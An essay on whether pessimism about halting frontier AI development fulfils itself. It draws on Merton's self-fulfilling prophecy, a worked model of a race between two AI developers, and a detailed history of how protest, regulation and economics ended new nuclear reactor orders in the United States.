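# Is pessimism about halting AI development self-fulfilling? Evidence from technologies that were restrained

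## The claim that AI cannot be stopped, and how such a belief could make itself true

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, known in the industry as frontier AI. Many people, including some who run those companies, think the technology could end in catastrophe. Many of them also think that nobody can halt or substantially slow AI development, whatever people want. People who make this infeasibility claim usually argue that advanced AI is too useful to leave unbuilt, and that if one company or country holds back, a less careful one will go ahead. Critics reply that governments have restrained other powerful technologies, and that the claim helps to make itself true because people who believe it do not try to restrain AI.

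Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, restated part of the claim on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. Only the first reason bears on whether a pause could work, and there he assumes that authoritarian states would continue development. The other two are reasons for not wanting a pause.

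Amodei does want AI development to slow down, a view he came to during 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. So a person can believe a halt is impossible and still ask for a slowdown.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had argued against this kind of pessimism four years earlier. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticized a double standard among people who feared extinction from AI. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI and thought this reasonable, but they called it unrealistic to persuade people not to build the dangerous kind. Grace guessed that slowing AI was "probably" wise, and was more confident that people should think about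 it before dismissing it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely brought the argument to a wider public in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). He disputed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across the board, is inevitable. Technology comes from human choices, he wrote, and people have chosen against valuable technologies before, including gene-splicing experiments, human cloning, nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He also argued that governments care about employment and stability as well as growth, so their goals may differ from those of investors. And he thought AGI would be easier to restrain than fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because AGI does not exist yet and nobody depends on it. That comparison weakens as firms and governments stake more money on AGI's arrival.

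### Three versions of the claim

In one version of the claim, the world will follow a set technological path whatever anyone decides. Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, stated this view when he retired in May 2005. Techdirt's *Grove Retires, Makes Pitch For His Own Moore-Like Law* (2005) reports that he conceded the law can delay technology, but said technology always wins and "will flow around legal barriers".

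Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, offers a theory for the same conclusion. It is a movement of technologists that began online in 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names the field of AI safety as one of the movement's chief adversaries. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. In their account, life is one such arrangement, intelligence is a faster one, and markets do the same for a whole civilization, so the universe favors futures with more intelligence. The movement's manifesto, which Lovely quotes, concludes that the engine of "technocapital" cannot be stopped. The notes also argue that government officials see only part of what happens in society and model it crudely, which makes accurate control of so chaotic a system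 "practically impossible".

Even if the physics is right, a tendency of this kind gives no reason to expect AGI in 2030 rather than 2130. The argument about control is better, but it concerns steering a technology well, and slowing one down takes much less skill. As Grace puts it, ruining a car takes far less understanding than making it run, and poorly informed rules slow things down every day without anyone intending it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord complain that over-regulation slows progress, so they accept that regulation can slow it. Lovely asks why anyone who really thinks AGI is inevitable would bother to persuade others of it.

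The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the idea most carefully in *The Future of Humanity*, where he called it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. On this view, if a society neglects one line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding continues. Eventually someone reaches the capability by another route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

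Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might stay too hard however long people worked on it, or people might never develop one that they could have. He also notes that the conjecture leaves open when each capability arrives, in what order, and whether anyone uses it, which are most of what a government would want to influence. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with Charles Babbage, who envisioned a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, so the conjecture held in this case. But Sandberg adds that workshops in Babbage's own time could probably have made the parts. If so, the machine was built some 170 years after it became possible.

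Grace gives another example, in which many more lives were at stake. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness at the time, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume, and the example supports her on timing.

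A second version of the infeasibility claim needs no theory of history, only the premise that rivals will not stop. Everyone might prefer a world without the race, but each still has to compete. Grace sets out the strongest form of this argument, which she credits to the writer Scott Alexander. A campaign for restraint works best on the people most willing to listen, so it slows the careful companies and the countries where the campaigners live. The reckless then arrive first, and restraint has made matters worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise warned that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He calls his own company's delay of six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, unilateral restraint, where one party holds back without a promise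 from the others, can last only weeks or months before that party loses its lead.

Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), also thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But these arguments depend on expectations, which can change. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the other side is serious, and then try hard to reach a deal. He treats whether China will stop as an open question, and would resume development, as slowly as he could without losing, if its leaders turned out to be determined to race regardless.

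The remaining version of the claim is that governments might agree to a ban but could not enforce it. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who argues that graphics processors, the chips that train AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He says that two years after the leading actor could build a world-destroying system, five others could too. In his view, if all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only delay such a system, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

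Sandberg's survey of past bans found none that was completely effective, but it found that bans can work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology in small, cheap, hidden places, where the incentives are strong, or where many parties have a say. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to distribute. It had more success restricting online gambling, by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments. Gamblers could still get around the law, but no large American market developed.

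AI falls on both sides of Sandberg's line. The most advanced models need enormous arrays of computers, with chips from an industry that Lovely calls absurdly monopolistic. He was answering an entrepreneur who had said that nobody could regulate AI development without controlling "every line of written code", which Lovely granted might be true if people could build AGI on a laptop. Because frontier training is large, expensive and visible, and depends on scarce chips, governments have a chokepoint through which to control it. They could make cloud providers halt large training runs that broke the rules, and could set the threshold high enough to affect only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run. But the incentives to develop AI are very strong, and algorithms are as portable as encryption was. A ban that relied on controlling chips would therefore probably hold for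 a while and then weaken, at a speed that depends on how quickly the cost of building a dangerous system falls. Yudkowsky's argument and Lovely's are closer than they look, because Yudkowsky accepts that restraint by the big actors would gain time, though only time, and Lovely thinks it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in five years or a hundred.

### Halting, slowing and regulating

All three versions are strongest against a permanent, worldwide halt and much weaker against a delay. Grace suspects that people mistakenly treat a stop that cannot last forever as if it would last no time at all, and a rule that would miss some dangerous projects as if it were worthless. She also distinguishes three meanings of "slowing down". Progress in general may become slower, for instance because funding falls. Researchers and money may move from riskier work to safer work. Or people may halt a category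 of work until they are confident it is safe, which for some systems could mean forever.

Regulation is different again, because it changes how developers work. A rule that they must test a model before release, for example, may delay them by a week or a decade. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 range from required risk assessments, which might not slow anyone, to speed limits on AI that improves itself.

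Past cases of restraint differ in whether the technology was delayed or banned, and in how much people wanted it. Safety rules that made nuclear reactors too expensive show that regulation can greatly slow a technology, but not that a government could have banned it while demand was high. The worldwide taboo on human cloning shows that a halt can last, though Sandberg thinks it lasted because hardly anyone wanted cloning. Grace, drawing partly on a spreadsheet by the researcher Matthijs Maas, lists about ten fields, from fracking to vaccine research, in which she guesses that caution or ethics has held back a lot of valuable progress. Her list is good evidence that restraint happens, but it mixes these different kinds of cases and leaves out the technologies that nobody managed to restrain.

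People also disagree about how much restraint the danger calls for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei proposes to ease off when the driver needs to stop. If Häggström is right, proof that governments can slow a technology is not very reassuring, though it would still refute half of the infeasibility claim.

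### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" and used it more narrowly than most people do now. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he wrote that it begins with "a false definition of the situation". People act on the false belief in ways they otherwise would not have, and their actions make it true.

Merton's example is an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing and holds a good part of its assets in cash. One Wednesday, a false rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors come to withdraw their savings, and the growing queue alarms others into joining. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so by the end of Thursday the bank has failed and the rumor has come true. Each depositor acted sensibly, given what the rest were doing. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where forecasting the return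 of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The fixed-path version of the infeasibility claim treats AI like the comet, as something predictions cannot change, while its critics think AI is more like the bank.

Merton saw that such a prophecy is hard to expose afterwards, because the person who spread the rumor can cite the bank's closure as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error". Arguments about whether AI can be stopped have the same problem. If nobody restrains AI, people who said it could not be stopped will feel confirmed, and the outcome will look the same whether they described a fact or helped to produce one.

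For the charge of self-fulfilling pessimism to stick in a given case, then, three things must hold:

1. Restraint was possible without the belief. The bank was solvent.
2. The belief changed what people did. Depositors who would have stayed at home went to the bank.
3. What they did caused the failure. It was the withdrawals that broke the bank, and not, say, a fraud that came to light the same day.

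In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) offers a test that covers all three, which is to change only the belief and see whether the outcome changes. If it does not, the belief merely followed the facts. He stresses that the test is hard to apply outside an experiment, since banks do sometimes fail because they are insolvent, and the people involved cannot tell those failures from ones caused by belief.

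Biggs also warns against taking a stated belief for a motive. Merton had argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they thought them less intelligent, and that the poor schooling then produced the poor results. Biggs suspects the belief was more of a rationalization for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. The same doubt applies to a company that says it must build AI because others will. If it would build AI anyway, for the money or the science, its pessimism is an excuse and doesn't explain its decision. Lovely suspects that AI's boosters talk of inevitability to avoid an argument they would lose with the public. Such talk might still influence listeners even when the speaker is cynical. For example, a legislator might drop a bill because she has heard that regulation is futile.

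There is some evidence that the belief has changed how people who worry about AI behave. Grace describes a "can't do attitude" among her acquaintances, who looked for reasons why slowing AI could not work and were never as persistent about it as they were about technical research. She says the field of technical safety would have ended in 2005 if people had treated it the same way. She acknowledges that this is one person's view of one community, and it does not show that those people could have slowed AI if they had tried. That depends on how much influence they had. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, but admits that she has little evidence for it.

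A prediction can also change people's behavior in a way that prevents the predicted event, which Merton calls the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. A loud enough warning that nothing can stop AI might frighten governments into stopping it. Merton thought people must abandon the original assumption to break the circle, but he did not think they would do so just because someone showed it was false. He expected little from education campaigns because beliefs of this kind have social causes of their own. By that reasoning, an essay proving that restraint is possible would weaken the belief less than seeing a rival hold back.

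### Grace's race, worked through

Whether pessimism about a rival can make itself true depends on the payoffs of racing, which Grace illustrates with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI or to pass. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one builds, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If both build, neither takes anything. Grace varies the chance that building destroys everyone, in which case each player loses 10 units. That chance is zero in an ordinary arms race, 50% in what she calls the "safety-or-suicide race", and 100% in the "suicide race".

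It is easier to see the whole range with the chance of destruction left as a variable, p. A player who builds alone pays 1, then gains 10 with probability 1 − p or loses 10 with probability p, which comes to 9 − 20p. The one who passes while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe. If both build, each pays 1 and loses 10 with probability p. These are player A's expected payoffs (B's are the mirror image):

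| | B passes | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 0 | −10 |
| **A builds** | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Now let q be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will build. Passing is worth −10q to A. Building is worth (1 − q)(9 − 20p) + q(−1 − 10p), which multiplies out to 9 − 20p − 10q + 10pq. The term −10q stands on both sides and drops out. A should therefore build when 9 − 20p + 10pq is greater than zero, or in other words when

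q > (20p − 9) / (10p).

At Grace's value of p = 0.5, the threshold for building is 20%. Suppose each player thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will build. Both then build, and each can expect to lose 6, when both could have passed and lost nothing. Their fear was mostly wrong at first, but it came true because they acted on it. If each had put the chance at 15%, both would have passed. The run on Merton's bank and the AI race are both coordination games, in which each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

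The threshold rises quickly with p, from 50% at p = 0.6 to 80% at p = 0.75. Below p = 0.45 there is no threshold, because building is the better choice even for a player who is certain that the other will pass. At p = 0.2, for example, building beats passing by 7 units if the other player builds and by 5 if the other passes. This is a true arms race, in which each player who expects the other to build is correct and more trust would not help. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for building, would help. Above p = 0.9 building is never the better choice, because if the other side builds, joining in only adds the cost of construction to a near-certain loss. Pessimism about the rival can therefore fulfil itself only when p is between 0.45 and 0.9.

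Grace says the payoffs are invented, so they can't be used to turn an estimate of AI's real danger into an answer. The model's lesson is that there are three regimes, whose borders shift with the assumptions. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, while losing to a rival still counts as a loss of 10. The same arithmetic puts the lower border at about 8% and leaves the upper one at 90%. A player who saw a 10% risk of extinction would now be in a coordination game instead of a plain arms race. Grace mentions surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, so a dispute about how bad extinction is compared with defeat can decide which game people think they are in.

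The players may also disagree about p. If B thinks the risk is 20%, B will build regardless of what A does. Even if A thinks the risk is 60%, A will build too if it knows B's estimate, because losing 7 is better than losing 10. A's pessimism about stopping is then accurate, and the error, if there is one, is in B's estimate of the danger. So the second version of the infeasibility claim can be true when a rival does not see the risk, even if it would be false of a rival who did.

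The choice between building and passing is cruder than the one companies face, which is mostly about speed and care. Grace tried a second kind of model, in which each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one run, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into capability, and a player who puts everything into safety cannot finish first. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace has a low opinion of these models but thinks they are better than the intuitions they replace.

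In the simple game, the players also choose only once, at the same moment, without talking. Grace thinks that two players who can communicate have a decent chance of both passing. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one way this could happen. A company stops training more capable models and says that it will start again if the others do not follow. This limits what it loses if its rivals keep racing, and gives them a reason to revise their own estimate of q. But Irving thinks the condition is difficult to apply, because the company must judge whether the others have followed from ambiguous evidence about other people's intentions, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

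### What to ask of the historical cases

Governments, companies and scientists have tried to restrain a number of technologies, sometimes successfully, and we can ask the same questions about each. We cannot rerun any of these histories to see what would have happened if people had held different beliefs.

How much a past restraint can tell us about AI depends on who wanted it, what people gave up, who else could have gone ahead, how long it lasted and why it ended, if it did. A ban that the public or the scientists themselves demanded differs from one that a competitor lobbied for. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949 largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban. If people gave up little, or had a substitute that did much the same job, the restraint's success is weak evidence about a technology that everyone wants. If nobody else could have gone ahead, the case didn't test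 whether restraint can survive the fear of rivals. A five-year delay and a fifty-year ban support different claims. Cheaper technology, a rival's breach, a change of government and a loss of faith in the restraint itself can all end a restraint, but only the loss of faith would be a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one that ruined Merton's bank.

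## Nuclear power in the United States: protest, regulation and cost

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 nuclear power reactors between 1953 and 2003, with no orders after 1978, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. By the end of that period, 132 of the reactors had received a license to run at full power, 124 had been cancelled, and work on the other three had stopped. Lovely and others who think governments can restrain AI cite nuclear power as a precedent because the United States ended up with far fewer reactors than it had planned. It is a precedent for restraint only if protest and regulation caused the orders to stop, which people have debated for decades.

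### The order boom and the first protests

The US government wanted nuclear power partly because it feared Soviet competition. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Congress opened the technology to private companies the next year. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the regulator's own history, that Congress was motivated more by world leadership and prestige than by any shortage of electricity. The new law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it.

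Utilities hesitated because reactors were expensive and nobody had much experience with them. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money at that price but hoped to convince utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. But utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 29 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought. Many of the new designs were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had yet operated one much above 200.

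Utilities' unfounded belief that reactors were cheap also drove this boom. General Electric's price had persuaded them, and they acted on the belief together, in what one executive called the "great bandwagon market". Unlike the run on Merton's bank, their orders did not make the belief true, and the plants turned out to be very expensive.

The first protests were local. In 1963 and 1964, residents helped to stop plans for reactors in the middle of New York City and at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault. Fallout from weapons tests had already made people afraid of radiation. Later in the decade, environmentalists objected that cooling water from nuclear plants warmed rivers. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that if every American received the permitted dose of radiation, 17,000 more people a year would get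 cancer. Most radiation specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the danger, since the whole population could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. The AEC nevertheless proposed to cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100.

The most damaging dispute was about emergency cooling. By 1967 the AEC's experts had concluded that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the core melted, the containment building might not hold. Safety therefore depended on the emergency system that would flood the core with new water. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested such a system on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break as the original coolant. The model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the result did not show that existing plants were unsafe. But the AEC did not disclose the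 tests, even to the congressional committee that oversaw it, and rushed out interim rules. When the news emerged, the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, attacked the rules as vague, and some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists shared its doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC decided to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss the environment in a licensing hearing only if someone raised the subject. It feared that doing more would greatly lengthen its reviews. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, which was being built on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals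 court ruled that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. That autumn he told the industry that the agency would no longer fight battles on its behalf.

The Calvert Cliffs ruling frightened utilities whose plants were nearly finished, but utilities still ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 42 in 1973, more than in any other years.

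Critics had long complained that an agency promoting a technology should not also police it. The oil embargo of 1973 finally led to the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), when Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could license reactors faster. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving research and promotion to one agency and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split, which many people now associate with stricter regulation, began partly as an attempt to speed up licensing. The NRC opened in January 1975, and utilities ordered four reactors that year.

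### Three Mile Island and Shoreham

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not make this clear, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped. Over the next two decades, careful studies found no increase in cancer nearby attributable to the accident. But some 144,000 people had left their homes, and a poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than favored it, although the public did not want to close existing ones.

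After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licenses until February 1980. It then required better training and control rooms, as well as evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles of a plant, and put at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Still, based on the Energy Information Administration's yearly figures, 51 of the 132 reactors received their full-power license after the accident, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 12.5% in 1978 to about 20% in 2003. Over the same period, utilities gave up on 71 other reactors, some long after work had begun. The NRC's list of cancelled units includes two at Marble Hill in Indiana and two at Midland in Michigan, which had construction permits before their owners abandoned them in 1985 and 1986.

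The evacuation rule gave opponents a new way to stop a finished plant, because the NRC could not force a state to help write the plan. The Long Island Lighting Company had held a permit to build its Shoreham plant in New York since 1973. Governor Mario Cuomo's administration said that nobody could evacuate Long Island and refused to take part in planning. Shoreham received a full-power license in April 1989. Two months later, before the plant had ever run commercially, the company shut it down permanently because it had agreed not to operate it in return for concessions from the state.

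Massachusetts tried the same thing against Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided to accept a utility's own plan if a state refused to cooperate, and in 1990 it let Seabrook open, 17 years after the owners had applied to build it. The plant cost more than $6 billion. Yankee Rowe, a much smaller plant in Massachusetts, had taken four years from application to license in the 1950s and cost $39 million. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost over 20 times as much, before adjusting for inflation.

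### How pressure became delay, and delay became cost

Under the 1954 law, a utility needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it. The AEC granted the construction permit before settling every safety question so that building could start early. Opponents could therefore object twice, but by the second time the utility had already spent most of the money. In the early 1970s, opponents contested more and more of the hearings.

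The regulator was also short of people. Between 1965 and 1970 its staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, and the average time to review a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Much of this delay came from the boom itself, which brought many applications for reactors larger than anyone had run.

Lawsuits lengthened the delays, and opponents could get results without winning in court. Walker and Wellock describe how utilities resisted building cooling towers that would protect rivers, then found that litigation and delay cost more than the towers. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways had cooling towers.

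Rules also changed during construction, so a utility that had poured concrete to one standard might have to tear some of it out to meet another. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 1988 government cost database that attributed rising costs to the spread of safety rules, designers' reactions to them, rework as requirements kept changing, and the low worker morale that resulted from all three.

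A utility borrows most of the price of a plant and earns nothing from it until it opens, so every year of delay adds interest. Suppose a plant costs $3 billion in labor and materials, and the utility borrows $500 million at the start of each of six years. If the interest rate is 10% and the plant opens on time at the end of the sixth year, the debt by then is

500 × (1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁶) ≈ $4.24 billion.

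Now suppose the finished plant waits four more years for its license. The debt grows by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, to $6.21 billion. The wait has added almost $2 billion, though nobody has built anything more. (A delay during construction costs less, because the utility has borrowed less by then. If it had spread the same $3 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $5.3 billion.)

At 5% interest the same four-year wait would add less than $0.8 billion:

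| | 5% interest | 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Opens on time** | $3.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| **Opens four years late** | $4.3 billion | $6.2 billion |

A plant finished late and financed at 10% costs $2.6 billion more than one finished on time and financed at 5%. Delay alone adds about $0.8 billion, and the higher rate alone adds about $0.7 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion or so arises only when both happen together, as they did in the 1970s and early 1980s. The increase therefore can't be divided into one percentage caused by regulators and another caused by bankers.

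### What stopped the orders

Reactor orders fell sharply years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident alone cannot explain the industry's decline. Orders dropped from 42 in 1973 to 28 in 1974 and four in 1975, and utilities placed only 13 in the four years before the accident. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 53 reactors, or 43% of the 124 they would eventually cancel. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of cancellations from 1960 to 2010 came before the accident. They think the industry was already in serious trouble and that the accident made it worse.

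The trade magazine POWER traces the trouble of the early 1970s to low forecasts of demand, difficulty in raising money, state approvals and competition from coal. Demand for electricity had been doubling about every decade, and a utility that orders a plant to meet the demand it expects in ten years does not need it if growth slows. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, on which they had spent an estimated $10 billion. Existing plants later reduced the need for new ones by running more of the time. Between 1990 and 2003 the number of working reactors fell from 112 to 104, but their total output rose by about a third, roughly the output of two dozen large new reactors.

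But reactors had also become much more expensive, and the increase began well before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that construction costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors started after 1967 and finished before the accident. Regulation could account for some of that, since the AEC and then the NRC were adding rules throughout the period. The attempt to build giant plants from experience with small ones could also have contributed.

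*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) calculated the full cost of electricity from each of 99 American reactors. It concluded that the industry's cost projections for its next reactors were so far below the historical medians that they needed special justification. The study was not designed to estimate how much of the past cost was due to regulators.

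*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the accident, in the version of the data in the AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*. In most of the other countries costs rose much less, and in South Korea they fell. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, concluded from this that nothing in the technology makes it more expensive over time. It noted that a single South Korean utility designs, builds and runs all the country's reactors.

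In *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke reports from the same data that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. He attributes the increase to physical rework that the NRC required. The figure excludes interest, which suggests that construction itself became more expensive. But costs were already rising steeply before the accident, so it cannot account for all of the difference between the later and earlier plants.

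Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object strongly to this work in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. They argue that it makes no economic sense to leave out interest for plants that take a decade to build, and the example above suggests how much of the cost that can omit. They also say that the French figures omit €10 billion of construction costs, and that small demonstration reactors from the 1950s say little about modern ones. Costs clearly fell in the modern period only in South Korea, and its figures came from the utility, without an independent audit. These problems weaken the claim that costs need not rise. They do less to weaken the finding that costs rose more in the United States than elsewhere, which matters more for judging American policy.

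Eash-Gates and colleagues came closest to measuring regulation's effect on costs. They compared 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a standard design did not make plants cheaper, and in three of the four designs studied, the first plant was the cheapest. They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and tracked them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and supervision, made up 72% of the increase.

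They modeled the containment building in more detail. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on the site, and the rest to design changes, which often had several purposes, and a decline in productivity. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by half. In one survey of nuclear sites, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, or were waiting for other crews.

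People who blame bad management and people who blame the NRC can both use these results. The 30% counts only direct interference. According to the study, regulation may also have affected design and productivity, so its true share is probably higher. But the containment made up only 3–4% of a plant's direct cost, and no study has measured regulation's share for the whole plant.

Cheap gas, another common explanation, came too late to explain the collapse of orders. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) quotes a nuclear executive who expected in 1970 that gas would become "absolutely unavailable in the long term". Cheap gas does help explain why orders did not return. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it 15 years before its license expired. Physics Today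 lists low gas prices and slow growth in demand among the reasons for such closures.

The best test of the regulatory explanation came in the 2000s, when the government wanted reactors again. Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle the expected applications, according to the energy think tank EIRP (2026). The NRC licensed fourteen new reactors, but utilities built only two of them. By then the 2008 financial crisis had halted growth in electricity demand and gas was cheap, though fear of delays like those of the 1970s may also have deterred utilities. Even AIER (2026), a free-market research institute that wants the government to withdraw from nuclear power, blames the complexity of the technology as well as policy.

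Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates probably did most to end new reactor orders in 1974 and 1975, when costs were already rising. Protest and regulation then made the unfinished plants much slower and more expensive to complete, and stopped a few outright, such as Shoreham. After that experience, and with cheaper gas plants available, utilities had little reason to order more. Regulation was one of several causes of the long halt, and a large one.

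### A technology held back, or caution that overshot

Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), concludes from this history that technological development is not inevitable. He writes that small groups of advocates can block individual projects and build on that success to form national movements. The American movement never won a national vote against nuclear power, but the result was still what Heninger calls "almost a de facto moratorium". He cannot say whether activists intended to make reactors too expensive to compete or whether the NRC just had no incentive to let anyone build them.

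The case is mixed evidence against the infeasibility claim. It refutes Andy Grove's view that technology always flows around legal barriers, since a wealthy country with the knowledge and companies to build reactors went from 1978 to 2013 without starting one. But nobody in authority ever decided that the country should stop. Utilities could also buy coal and gas plants that made the same electricity, so they gave up much less than a country would by giving up a technology with no substitute. Restraint also did not have to overcome the fear of rivals that Murray had expressed in 1953. Other countries kept building, but an extra reactor in France took nothing away from the United States. In Grace's game, this would be a race in which losing does almost no harm.

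The same history is also a warning against too much caution. Heninger estimates what Americans would have gained each year if new reactors had replaced coal for a fifth of their electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours. He uses a death rate of 25 per terawatt-hour for coal, mostly from air pollution, and 0.03 for nuclear power. By his estimate, the switch would have saved about 20,000 lives, $30 billion in climate damage and $16 billion in electricity costs a year. Replacing gas instead would have saved about 2,000 lives and $20 billion in climate damage a year, with little difference in the price of power.

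The estimate of lives is fairly robust if one accepts that the reactors would have existed, but that is a big assumption. Heninger reaches his $16 billion figure by assuming that a different regulatory system could have made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. He supports this partly with South Korean construction costs, which Koomey and colleagues distrust. If weak demand would have stopped many of the orders anyway, regulators are responsible for only some of the deaths. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, put the avoidable total far higher, at 2.3 million deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide. They start from the old goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, almost four times the number ever ordered.

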